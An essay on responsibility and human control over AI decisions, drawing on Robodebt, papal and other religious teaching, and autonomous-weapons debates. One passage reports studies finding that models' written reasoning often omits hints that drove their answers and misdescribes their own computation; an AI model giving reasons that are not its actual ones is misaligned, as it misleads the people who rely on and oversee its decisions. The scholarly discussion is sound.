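Writers in this debate use "responsibility" in different senses. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* notes that some ask who deserves punishment, while Maximilian Kiener asks who is obliged to explain and justify what happened. Matthias is mostly concerned with harmful outcomes, so the gap he describes shrinks as machines improve. It would close if the benefits agent made no mistakes, but Tasioulas's complaint would still apply to all 10,000 reviews.

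Vallor and Vierkant attribute to Johannes Himmelreich and Deborah Johnson the common reply that whoever uses a system they know to be unpredictable is responsible for using it. The office knew that its agent would get about 7% of cases wrong, which seems enough to make the office pay compensation. But if the claimant asks why a stay in hospital counted against her, saying that the agent makes fewer mistakes than the staff doesn't answer her question.

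### People who could find no one to answer

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used an automated system to claim debts that people struggled to dispute. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income she had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then spent six months unemployed appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported no income. The government expected her to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were years old. Its early letters did not include the compliance team's telephone number.

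When Justice Bernard Murphy of Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement over Robodebt in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. In 2023 the Royal Commission into the scheme called it "neither fair nor legal". Robodebt also plainly miscalculated debts, and most of its victims would have had nothing to dispute if the sums had been right. The scheme is therefore better evidence that people need a way to correct errors than that they need a human even when the decision is correct.

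In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham describe two smaller American cases that separate these needs a little better. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost a job at the Red Cross because a background-check company, ChoicePoint, had confused her with a woman of the same name in Illinois who faced a drug charge. ChoicePoint said it could not alter the sources it drew its data from, so another "instant" report would repeat the error. Taylor then found at least ten other companies with false reports about her.

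Carmen Arroyo wanted to bring her son Mikhail home after an accident left him unable to walk, speak or care for himself. Her building's manager refused him because a screening product called CrimSAFE had reported a disqualifying record. The report did not describe the record, and Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime. Rubel and colleagues argue that Arroyo suffered a wrong beyond losing the home, because she did not know enough to contest the decision.

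Even if the report had been right and Mikhail did have an old conviction, his mother could have argued that it should not matter now, since he could hardly be a danger to the neighbours. She would therefore still have had a complaint if every fact had been correct. But a human manager did make the final decision in her case, and he could not answer her because he had adopted a conclusion without knowing the grounds for it. Putting a person in charge therefore does not guarantee that someone can answer for the decision.

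### Whether a language model can answer

The argument is easy to make against CrimSAFE because it gave no reasons. But an agent built on a language model can write a full justification, consider an objection and concede a point. If answering for a decision means giving good reasons on request, such an agent may do it better than a caseworker who has only four minutes.

Some evidence suggests that the reasons a model gives for its output are unreliable reports of how it reached that output. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave two models multiple-choice questions with an added hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, their written reasoning mentioned the hint an average of 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Another team at the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey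 and colleagues (2025), traced how an earlier Claude model added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, but when the researchers asked the model for its method, it described the school method of carrying the one.

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But the experiments show that a model can give a sensible reason that was not its actual one, which is what Tasioulas objects to in Volokh's proposal. A claimant might then rebut the stated reason without changing the decision, because it was based on something else in her file.

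People also give false reasons for what they do. Vallor and Vierkant cite research suggesting that we often do not know why we acted and make up a reason when asked, though they note that psychologists dispute how well some of this research replicates. They compare this with the way language models confabulate when challenged about their mistakes. If giving false reasons disqualifies a machine from making a decision, it should also disqualify many caseworkers.

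An agent whose stated reasons always matched the process behind its decisions would pass Tasioulas's test for explanation but still fail his test for answerability, because it would not have committed itself to anything. This difference has some practical effect at step 5 of the moral address. A caseworker who admits that he was wrong about the hospital stay has given his word, and the claimant can reproach him if he does the same thing next year. If an agent writes the same admission, the claimant can rely on it only if the office makes sure that the agent treats later cases accordingly, so the promise is really the office's.

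### When the office answers for its agent

The office could therefore answer on the agent's behalf, as organisations routinely do for their staff. A minister answers in parliament for decisions she never saw, and a caseworker has to deal with complaints about a retired predecessor's files. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* reports that the philosopher Christian List goes further and suggests that AI systems might themselves bear responsibility as organisations do.

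Tasioulas agrees that humans remain answerable for choosing and designing a system, and calls this "a vitally important point". But he thinks this differs in kind from a judge's answerability. A judge answers directly to one person for one decision, while designers answer diffusely to everyone the system affects. An official who can only defend the office's choice of software has not answered to the woman who was in hospital for the decision in her case.

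The office can do better by giving her case to an official who reads the file, hears her objection and has the power to reverse the result. If he confirms the decision, he does so for his own reasons, which now explain why it stands. He has made the kind of commitment that Tasioulas describes, though later than a judge would. This is the appeal rule, and it seems to meet most of the demand for answerability with far fewer than 10,000 human reviews. It still fails a claimant who never objects, and one who does object may lose her payment while she waits, unless the office keeps paying her until the official replies.

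Some courts involve a human earlier, before the decision takes effect. *Commentary on John Tasioulas* describes reports that Chinese courts use an AI platform called Phoenix to draft judgments, which judges then review and sign. The *Global Times* reported in April 2025 that Phoenix had been used in more than 15,000 cases and had raised efficiency by nearly 40%. A judge who signs a judgment agrees to answer for it, though a person who signs without real control may only be there to take the blame.

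Da Silva (2024), in *When to fill responsibility gaps*, proposes conditions for calling on someone in this way. The harm must be more than trivial and possible for someone to address, the gap must be unavoidable or justified, and a specific person must have reason to take responsibility. Addressing the harm must also achieve a good connected with responsibility that nothing else would achieve. A wrongly stopped benefit probably meets these conditions if the office names the official in advance.

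### Whether the gap is peculiar to AI

*Uncovering the gap* (2025) reduces the responsibility gap in AI to two older problems, both of which large offices had long before they had computers. The first is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none seems responsible for it. The second is whether a group can be responsible as a group.

Vallor and Vierkant also doubt that a lack of knowledge and control makes AI special. They imagine a doctor who misses a diagnosis and cannot say why, even afterwards. She is still responsible, and her patient can still demand something from her. Following the philosopher Antony Duff, they count an apology, a remedy or a change of practice as ways of answering. A person can even answer for something she did not do. If a passing driver damages a car she borrowed from a friend, she owes the friend an account of what happened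 and perhaps some help with the police report. Similarly, a caseworker could answer for what the agent did.

Vallor and Vierkant think responsibility is a skill that people keep up through the reactions of others, rather than a fixed trait. When a doctor harms a patient, the patient is angry, the doctor feels ashamed, and she takes more care next time. This works because each is vulnerable to the other. The patient can lose her health, and the doctor can lose her reputation and her job. A machine has nothing comparable at stake. The people behind it could be vulnerable in this way, but they are often scattered across several teams and companies, and none of them faces the person who was harmed. Vallor and Vierkant call this a vulnerability gap and regard it as the more serious problem.

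Their doubt about the usual gap therefore leaves the claimant with a more practical complaint. She needs to be able to reach a person who has something to lose by ignoring her, and it matters little whether anyone could have predicted the agent's mistake. An old-fashioned office that passed her from desk to desk would have failed her in the same way, although at least one caseworker there would have handled her file. When an agent runs the whole case, there may be no such caseworker.

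### Gaps that some philosophers welcome

John Danaher argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that a responsibility gap is sometimes a good thing. Some choices are tragic, in that every option does a serious wrong, and making them is a heavy burden. People can respond by accepting that "it is our moral responsibility to decide" (quoted in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*), which Danaher calls responsibilisation. They can also delegate the choice, and he thinks delegating it to a machine has a smaller moral downside than delegating it to another person, provided we accept the resulting gap. A hospital with one bed and two dying patients might have reason to do this. A benefits review is rarely tragic in that sense, since the claimant usually either meets the conditions or does not.

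In *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) argue more broadly that it can be bad for someone to be responsible for wrongdoing, even if it causes no distress. They say this gives us some reason to prefer a machine wherever the risk of wrongdoing is high. The caseworkers will be at fault for some of the 1,200 wrong decisions they make each year. If the agent takes over, its 700 mistakes may be nobody's fault.

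The argument is about what is good for the people who decide, so the claimant could fairly reply that a caseworker's clean record does not help her. But she may not need to reject the argument, because Shoemaker's division allows a person to be answerable without being open to blame. The official who hears her objection did not make the agent's mistake, but he can still explain what went wrong, apologise for the office and restore her payment.

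## Catholic and other religious teaching

Popes Francis and Leo XIV both argued that some decisions should stay with humans, partly because algorithms threaten mercy and partly on grounds of conscience and responsibility. Suppose a woman failed to report some earnings two years ago, and the rules now allow the benefits office to stop her payments. She admits this and says she has since put her affairs in order. The office has made no mistake for an appeal to correct, so she is asking for mercy. The popes' texts differ in authority and in how much they forbid.

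### From caution to prohibition

Francis first set out the argument from mercy on 27 March 2023, in a speech to the Minerva Dialogues, a yearly meeting in Rome between technologists and Church representatives. According to the Vatican's *Audience with participants in the “Minerva Dialogues” meeting* (2023), he said that data alone cannot measure a person's fundamental value, and he urged caution about leaving social and economic judgements to algorithms that process data on people's makeup and past behaviour. One reason he gave was that prejudice can contaminate such data, which better data could fix. He also gave a reason that would apply however good the data were. A person's past should not deprive her of the opportunity to change, so algorithms must not exclude "compassion, mercy, forgiveness, and above all, the hope that people are able to change".

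In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, Pope Francis said that algorithms must not set aside compassion, mercy and forgiveness (Vatican News, 2023).

In June 2024 Francis took a much broader position in an address to the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. In the prepared text, published in the Vatican's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), he says that decision-making "must always be left to the human person". He also calls for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and says that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*, from the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops, reports that he read only part of the speech aloud because time was limited. The full text went into the official record.

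*Antiqua et Nova* (2025) is a longer note from two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and one for culture and education. Francis approved it on 14 January, and the Vatican released it two weeks later, according to the USCCB's *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document*. *AI and the Vatican* explains that the note was not meant to correct errors, as the doctrinal department's documents often are. The note repeats the 2023 passage on mercy in full and adds that decisions about a patient's treatment should never pass to AI.

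Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in 2025, then made AI the subject of an encyclical, a formal letter in which a pope sets out Church teaching. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour. The Vatican published it on 25 May as *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). A commentary also called *Magnifica Humanitas* argues that the change from a note to an encyclical is important, because an encyclical carries the full weight of the Church's social teaching and a note from two departments does not.

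Leo rules out entrusting "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems (no. 198), but in no. 102 he warns only against delegating decisions to them fully. In nos. 102–105 he discusses work, credit and public services, as well as appeal and accountability.

| Text | Decisions concerned | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva address, 2023 | Social and economic judgements about people | Be cautious about delegating them |
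| G7 address, 2024 | Decision-making in general | Always leave it to people |
| G7 address, 2024 | Killing | No machine should ever choose it |
| *Antiqua et Nova*, 2025 | Medical treatment | Never delegate it to AI |
| *Magnifica Humanitas*, nos. 102–105, 2026 | Work, credit, public services | Do not delegate fully |
| *Magnifica Humanitas*, no. 198, 2026 | Lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions | Do not entrust them to artificial systems |

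A benefits review is a public service, so the warning in no. 102 applies to the case of the woman with the unreported earnings. The office could heed it by having a caseworker take some real part in the decision, or perhaps by giving her a proper appeal. It would not have to give every claimant a fully human decision, as the "never" rule would require.

Francis's sentence at the G7 would give her one, but taken literally it would also forbid much ordinary software. The reason he gives is narrower than the sentence. He says that people would have no hope if they lost the ability to make decisions about themselves and their own lives. This is a good reason to let the woman choose whether to apply for a benefit or accept a treatment. But when the office reviews her case, somebody else is deciding about her, whether a caseworker or an agent handles the file. In the same passage he asks for "a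 space for proper human control" over what AI programs choose, a more modest demand that an office could meet.

### What "irreversible" covers outside war

The word "irreversible" extends the prohibition in no. 198 beyond killing, but how far is unclear. Amputating a leg is plainly irreversible, and so is deporting someone to a country where the government will execute him. A prison sentence is harder to classify, because a court can quash the conviction but can't give back the time already served. Stopping a benefit is also hard to classify, because the office can repay the money, but a claimant who has lost her flat in the meantime may not get it back.

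The encyclical fits better with a narrow reading of "irreversible", on which a decision is irreversible when it causes a grave loss that no later decision could restore or fairly compensate. The prohibition would then cover a decision to take a child permanently from her parents, but not most benefits reviews. If any lasting effect made a decision irreversible, nearly every decision would qualify, because even the time someone spends disputing a bill can't be recovered. The prohibition would then extend to work, credit and public services, and Leo would have had little reason to give them a separate, milder warning.

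An AI agent complicates this because it can reach an irreversible result through reversible steps. The benefits agent might stop a payment, get no reply to its letter, close the file and notify the housing office, after which the landlord evicts the claimant. Staff could have undone each of the agent's steps on the day it took it. A rule that sends only irreversible decisions to a person would not have covered any of these steps unless the office had asked in advance where the sequence was likely to lead.

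The rule on medical treatment in *Antiqua et Nova* has a different scope, since it covers even a short course of antibiotics, which is usually neither lethal nor irreversible. The sensible reading allows an automated insulin pump, even though the pump adjusts a patient's dose throughout the day, because the doctor and the patient decide on the pump and its limits, and the pump carries out what they decided. The benefits office could make the same argument for its agent when the agent applies a fixed rule, such as a pension age, but not when a case needs a judgement about the individual.

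### Conscience and responsibility

At the G7 Francis distinguished choosing from deciding. A machine can choose among several possibilities by applying criteria or statistical inferences. Deciding also takes practical wisdom, which he called *phronesis*, and he said that human beings decide "in their hearts". (Just Tech's reading of Weizenbaum draws much the same distinction but swaps the two verbs.) Francis added that an ethical decision takes account of values and duties as well as outcomes. A lower error rate is an outcome, so on his view it counts in the agent's favour but cannot settle whether the office should use it.

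The Vatican note explains more fully why a machine cannot decide in this sense. It describes a moral agent as someone who decides freely, accepts the consequences and listens to her conscience. Between a human being and a machine, it says, only the human is such an agent. The note concludes that human decision-makers must bear ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI, and that there must be accountability at every stage of the process. People who use AI for a task and follow its results are responsible for the power they have delegated.

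That inference does not yet show that a human has to decide. If the office is still responsible for the power it has delegated to its agent, then delegation is compatible with responsibility, which supports the case for using the agent. The argument needs a further step to get from "people are responsible" to "people must decide". The note provides one for medicine. A doctor's responsibility for her patients requires her to use all her skill and intelligence in making choices about them, and she cannot do that if she passes the choices on. One could say the same of a judge, but less clearly of a caseworker whose job is mostly to check whether people meet a list of conditions.

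Leo's statement in no. 107 that a more moral AI would not be enough fits this account. Even if engineers trained an agent to answer moral questions better than most caseworkers do, on the Vatican's account it would still have no conscience and would not accept the consequences of what it did. But someone who thinks, as Semler does, that an agent needs only to understand and respond to moral reasons would not be persuaded.

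### Mercy

Francis's main example at the G7 was software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve the rest of his sentence at home. To predict whether he will offend again, the program uses the type of offence, his behaviour in prison and a psychological assessment, and it may also have access to his ethnic origin, education and credit rating. An unpaid parking fine from years earlier could count against him. Francis worried that judges who use such a program sometimes give it the last word in practice. He also said that human beings are always developing and can surprise us, and that a machine cannot take this into account.

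This is doubtful as a claim about prediction. If a program estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending at 30%, it also estimates a 70% chance that he won't, and it may well have learned from many prisoners who changed. The claim makes more sense if hope is different from a forecast. A mother who keeps a room ready for a son addicted to heroin may know the odds, but she keeps it ready because she wants him to be able to come back. A judge could likewise think that a prisoner ought to have some chance to become a different person even when the odds are poor, though she must also think about the people he might harm.

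Mercy goes further than hope because it involves giving something up. The person who shows it could insist on the full penalty but freely decides not to. If a bank's software writes off every debt below £10, the debtors are better off but nobody has forgiven them. The benefits office could program its agent to overlook a first failure to report earnings if the claimant has been honest for two years since. This humane rule might help more people than a tired caseworker would, but the woman would still be satisfying a rule, and she could have found out in advance that she did. On the religious view, she is asking somebody who knows what she did to decide not to hold it against her, and no calculation can make that decision for them.

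Between 2023 and 2026 the claim about mercy became stronger. Francis said that society must not let algorithms *exclude* mercy, and a benefits office could comply by letting an official override the agent. Leo says that automated systems do not *know* mercy, a claim about the systems themselves that would apply whatever procedures the office adopted. Yet in civilian matters such as benefits, he warns only against full delegation. This is consistent if the process needs someone capable of mercy but does not need that person to handle every file.

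Henderson and Brennan-Marquez tie mercy to role-reversal, whereas Francis bases it on the belief that the defendant can become a better person. A judge who could never imagine committing the crime might still hold that belief, so Francis's account does not require her to share the defendant's risks.

### Which steps need faith

*Antiqua et Nova* grounds dignity in the belief that God created human beings in his image. From this it concludes that a person's worth does not depend on what she can do, and that an unconscious patient or a suffering old person has full worth. Many non-believers share this conclusion, though they will reject the premise. Kant's account, which ties dignity to the capacity for morality, has more difficulty explaining why an unconscious patient has dignity.

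The note uses "conscience" in a religious sense, for a person's relationship with the supreme Good, and in an ordinary sense, for what tells her she ought not to do something. The argument about responsibility depends only on the ordinary sense. The argument about mercy does not depend on any religious premise, although people who believe that God has forgiven them have a further reason to think mercy matters.

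Faith matters most to the claim that machines can never have free will. The Vatican note describes a human being as a union of body and soul and places free will in the soul. If that is true, and machines have no souls, no amount of engineering will give a machine free will. Someone who doesn't believe in souls can rely only on what present systems lack, such as a body, and has to allow that a future machine might be different. The note itself says that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", and "currently", like Weizenbaum's "now", leaves open the possibility that a future machine could.

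Some believers may also regard the question as open. In 1950 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, considered a theological objection to thinking machines. He replied that it seemed to restrict God's power, since God could presumably give a machine a soul if he saw fit. A Catholic can answer that there is no reason to think God has done so. That answer is enough to keep the benefits agent from handling the woman's file, but the prohibition then depends on what God has chosen to do rather than on what is possible.

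### Jewish, Muslim and Southern Baptist positions

Conservative Judaism treats Jewish law as binding but open to development. In 2019, its Committee on Jewish Law and Standards approved a responsum (a reasoned answer to a question of religious law) on AI by Rabbi Daniel Nevins. Nevins had to consider agency, because Jewish law lets people appoint agents for many legal acts. The Talmud requires an agent to be a person of sound mind. As a rule, someone who sends an agent to commit a wrong is not liable for it, since the agent should have obeyed God instead. One Talmudic opinion restricts this rule to agents who are themselves subject to the commandments. On that opinion, the owner of a machine could not shift the blame to it, because a machine is not subject to the commandments. Like *Antiqua et Nova*, this reasoning keeps responsibility with people, but it relies on the law of agency and does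 not need a theory of what machines can understand.

Muslim scholars have paid particular attention to religious rulings. A fatwa is an opinion on Islamic law that a qualified scholar, called a mufti, gives on request. In August 2025 Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the state body that issues fatwas, hosted an international conference in Cairo on training muftis in the age of AI. Its leaders welcomed AI as a research aid but held that it could not replace the mufti. The traditional understanding of the office helps to explain this position, since a mufti has to know the questioner's circumstances as well as the texts, and he answers to God for what he tells her. A better program might learn to ask about her circumstances, so only the mufti's answerability to God gives a reason that does not depend on accuracy, and only a believer can accept that reason.

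The Southern Baptist Convention is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. Its public-policy arm, the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, published a statement of principles on AI in 2019 with the support of other evangelical leaders. The signatories accept that AI can inform moral decisions and that it often matches or exceeds human ability at processing data. They deny that people may hand over their moral accountability to any present or future AI, because God will judge only human beings. In war they require human oversight or review of any lethal action that AI carries out or substantially enables, and add that AI may reduce the loss of life. In 2023 the Convention itself adopted a resolution calling for human dignity to be central to any rules for AI and for leaders to develop and regulate the technology with great care.

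The Baptists' requirement on killing is looser than Leo's, since a commander could meet it by reviewing a target that a machine chose. Their argument also has the same difficulty as the Vatican's argument about responsibility. If God will judge the official for whatever his agent does, he has a good reason to be careful with it, but it does not follow that he must decide each case himself. The Cairo position avoids this difficulty because a fatwa is by definition a scholar's own opinion. If a program produces the text and no scholar adopts it, the questioner has received information about Islamic law, which may be correct, but not a fatwa. Few secular decisions are like this, since a person can pay the rent with a benefit whether an agent granted it by mistake or by calculation.

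### Objections and replies

The Vatican's texts usually set dignity against efficiency. *Antiqua et Nova* says that nobody may violate dignity for the sake of efficiency, and Francis criticised a "technocratic paradigm" that treats every problem as technical. This criticism applies to an office that adopts an agent to save on salaries, but much less well to one that adopts it because 500 fewer claimants a year would get a wrong decision. Those claimants have dignity too, and many of them are poor, a group for whom the Church asks special care. A defender of the dignity argument can reply that the office should keep its caseworkers and let the agent check their work, which might avoid many of the mistakes without handing over the decisions entirely. But if the caseworkers often overrule the agent when it is right, some of the 500 will still get a wrong decision.

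Medicine raises a similar conflict within Catholic teaching. The Vatican note supports using AI to bring health care to isolated people but forbids delegating treatment decisions to it. In a village with no doctor, a program that prescribes may be the only treatment anyone can get. The note's objection to replacing the relationship between doctor and patient is weak where no such relationship exists. A nurse or a distant doctor could take responsibility for the prescriptions, which would comply with the prohibition if they had time to consider them. If they did not, the Church would have to choose between keeping its rule and treating the patients, a case the note does not discuss.

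Francis also supported "algor-ethics", the ethical moderation of algorithms, and welcomed the 2020 Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of shared principles that companies and religious bodies can sign. A critic might ask why an agent with good principles built in should not be allowed to decide. The Church can consistently ask for such principles and still reserve some decisions for humans, just as a person can want safer cars and still think that children should not drive them. But the more the Church asks developers to build in, the more of its complaint about prejudice and carelessness they can meet, and the prohibition then has to rest on conscience and mercy alone.

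Mercy has its own difficulties as a basis for a right. Nobody is normally entitled to it, so it is hard to see how an office wrongs the woman by failing to offer it. It can also be uneven, since one caseworker may overlook her unreported earnings while another stops a man's payments for the same thing. And a caseworker needs some authority to be generous because the money belongs to the public, unlike that of a creditor who forgives a debt. The best reply is that she may be entitled to a hearing from someone who can say yes, even though she is not entitled to that answer. A legislature can give officials limited discretion to grant such requests and have a supervisor compare their decisions, which would reduce the unevenness but leave officials less free. This reply supports a hearing for claimants who want to ask for mercy, but it gives no reason to remove the agent from the thousands of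 reviews in which the claimant qualifies and only wants the payment to continue.

Finally, a secular state should not impose a rule whose only justification is a doctrine that many of its citizens reject. This would be a serious objection to a law that reserved decisions for humans because machines have no souls. It is a much weaker objection to a law that does so because claimants need someone who can take responsibility or show mercy, since citizens can assess those reasons without sharing the popes' faith. Legislators who rely on those reasons should be ready to reconsider the law if machines change, whereas a bishop who supports the same law may see no need to.

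## Meaningful human control, from weapons to civilian decisions

The popes' prohibition on machines that kill has a secular counterpart in the debate over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from that debate and means control by people who understand a system, can change what it does and bear responsibility for it. Writers have since applied it to cars, hospitals and public offices. On the most careful account of the phrase, an office can have meaningful control of its agent without any human deciding the benefits claimant's case, so such control would not guarantee her the human decision she wants.

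### Control over each attack

Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty article that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control". In 2013 the British government was promising that its weapons would always remain under human control, and Article 36 asked what would count as control. It proposed that humans should have meaningful control over each attack.

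Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the thinking in a 2016 paper for the organisation. They started from the view, which they expected most people to share, that a machine applying force without any human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts him to, without understanding what is going on, does not really have control. Control in their sense requires predictable technology, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, time for someone to judge and intervene, and a person who is accountable for the result.

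This demand is strict because it refers to individual attacks. A general who approves a type of weapon for a whole war has some control over it, but he has not considered the attack that kills a particular person. The manager who buys the benefits agent is in much the same position.

### Why a lawful killing might still wrong the victim

The philosopher Peter Asaro gave a reason other than safety for demanding human control in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). Human rights law forbids arbitrary killing, and Asaro argued that a killing is arbitrary unless a human being has considered whether that particular use of force is justified. He drew on legal proceedings, where people have to weigh evidence, interpret the law and understand what is at stake. On his view, soldiers and states have a duty not to pass that judgement to a machine. The duty applies in each case, so nobody can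 fulfil it in advance by writing good software.

In a 2013 report, Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a version of the objection that does not depend on how accurate the weapons are. He asked whether letting lethal robots decide whom to kill might be inherently wrong even if they could obey the laws of war and would save lives overall. "Machines lack morality and mortality", he wrote, and so they should not have the power of life and death over people. He later added that the target of such a machine cannot appeal to the humanity of anyone on the other side.

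George Orwell described a case where that humanity made a difference. As a volunteer in the Spanish Civil War, he had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers. Shooting him would have been lawful, but Orwell held his fire, partly because a man in that state was "visibly a fellow-creature". An autonomous weapon that recognised the man as an enemy soldier would have shot him without breaking the law.

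The need for a human is more urgent in war than in the benefits office. A claimant who loses her payment can still object, appeal and get an apology, but a dead man can't, so any human judgement he is owed must come before the shot. In another way, though, war fits the dignity argument badly. Soldiers mostly attack people for belonging to the enemy's forces, without considering anything else about them, which falls short of the individual judgement that Susienka thinks people deserve.

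### Arkin's case for robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and related papers, he points out that a robot doesn't get angry or frightened, and that it need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure who someone is. It could also combine information from many sensors faster than a person, and report crimes by the soldiers next to it. He also designed an "ethical governor", a component that blocks any proposed use of force that would break the laws of war.

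Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property without need, and fewer than half agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. These findings count against the expectation that a human decision brings respect with it. Orwell's mercy and the abuses in Iraq both depended on soldiers having feelings, and an army that keeps soldiers in charge will see some mercy and some abuse.

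His claim about robots is a prediction, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in the laws of war, gives reasons to doubt it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes a soldier who lays down his weapon and raises his hands, movements that might look to a sensor like those of a soldier about to shoulder a weapon and fire. Whether someone is a lawful target can also depend on motive. A civilian who steals guns from a military base may become a target if he is helping the enemy, but not if he is stealing for personal gain.

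These are doubts about what machines can do, and better machines could remove them. Heyns's question would remain, because he already assumes that Arkin's prediction comes true. Arkin could still ask how many civilians should die to keep a human in charge. Heyns's argument gives no way to weigh those deaths against the wrong he describes.

### Whether dignity singles out machines

In *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016), the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argues that writers appeal to dignity too freely, and that a victim's dignity does not depend on whether a human pilot or an autonomous system carries out the attack. He gives much more weight to how many civilians an attack harms and how much fear people have to live in.

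Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, opposes autonomous weapons but has similar doubts. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019), she concludes that such weapons offend dignity in several senses, but that other weapons and technologies do too. She advises opponents to use several arguments rather than dignity alone.

Landmines support her point. The ICRC counts a mine that explodes when someone steps on it as a rudimentary autonomous weapon. It contains no AI, but nobody chose the person it kills. If the wrong lies in killing someone whom no human has considered, people were already committing it with mines long before they had computers.

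A defender of the dignity argument can reply that a person can be wronged without feeling any different. A neighbour who secretly reads a woman's letters wrongs her even if she never finds out. In the same way, a lack of recognition respect could wrong a victim who dies without knowing what killed him.

The defender can also accept Sharkey's point and condemn the landmine. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, although the ICRC explains the ban mainly by their indiscriminate effects. But she would then be objecting to all force that nobody has aimed at a chosen target. She would have little reason to treat an intelligent weapon as worse than a mine, and she would need to say whether an artillery crew that shells a wood has considered the people in it.

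### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to define meaningful control more precisely. They adapted an account of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that a person controls an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A woman who walks to the shop controls her walk because she would have stayed at home if she had heard that the shop was shut, whereas a sleepwalker would have gone anyway.

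Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to a whole system of people and machines, and set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** its conduct leads back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold her responsible for its effects.

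An agent can be accurate without meeting the tracking condition. If it judged claimants by their postcodes, it might usually be right about who is fit to work, but it would fail the condition if a postcode is no reason to stop a payment. An agent that responds to the right reasons can also make mistakes, for instance because a hospital has sent it the wrong records.

Neither condition requires a human to act at the moment of decision. In a benefits office, for example, an AI agent might propose decisions and a caseworker approve each one. Suppose the agent proposes to stop payments to the woman who missed her medical assessment because she was in hospital. It never checks for hospital stays, so it would have proposed the same thing if she had no good reason for missing the assessment. The tracking condition is therefore not met, even if the caseworker approves the decision.

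The caseworker takes the final step in all 10,000 reviews, but he sees only a one-line summary before he clicks "approve". He doesn't know how the agent treats missing records, his manager chose it for its price, and the supplier's engineers have never read the benefit rules. None of these people both understands how the agent affects claimants and accepts responsibility for it, so tracing fails as well.

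Another office lets its agent stop payments overnight with nobody watching. Before this agent treats an absence as a refusal, it asks the claimant what happened and checks her answer. If the records conflict, it keeps paying her. In tests, it changes its conclusion when relevant facts change and ignores irrelevant ones. The senior official who ran those tests knows where the agent tends to go wrong and can alter it or switch it off. She has agreed to answer for what it does, so claimants have her name. This arrangement meets both the tracking and tracing conditions, although no human has considered the claimant's case.

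Most claimants would probably be better off in the second office. They would also have someone to address, which the answerability argument requires in part. But if Asaro extended his argument to benefits, the second office would not satisfy him, because he wants a human to consider each case. It also falls short of Article 36's original demand for control over each attack. "Meaningful human control" can therefore mean control over a decision or over the system that makes it, and only control over each decision guarantees the claimant a caseworker.

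The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons count. An office under pressure to save money might want an agent that stops payments wherever the claimant seems unlikely to appeal, and the agent could respond to that wish perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can object that this is not a relevant moral reason, but their theory does not give a way to settle which reasons are. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020) later ranked reasons by how closely they connect to a system's behaviour, from a driver's wish to turn left to society's wish for safe roads. The ranking helps designers notice conflicts between these reasons, but not decide which should prevail.

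Tracing is difficult when a system learns in ways that nobody fully understands. Matthias concluded that nobody is responsible in such cases, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask designers to make sure that somebody understands the system and accepts responsibility. An office that can't find such a person lacks meaningful control of its agent. This person presumably need not understand every calculation, just as a manager need not understand a caseworker's brain, but needs to know in which cases the agent is likely to go wrong. The theory does not say exactly how much knowledge is enough.

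### The ICRC's position

The ICRC argues from existing law that human commanders and combatants must judge whether an attack is lawful, and that they remain accountable for that judgement. It says a human always decides to launch an autonomous weapon, so the weapon itself does not decide to attack. But the person who activates the weapon does not choose which person or object will trigger a strike, and probably will not know exactly when or where it will happen. She therefore has to judge in advance every strike the weapon might make while active.

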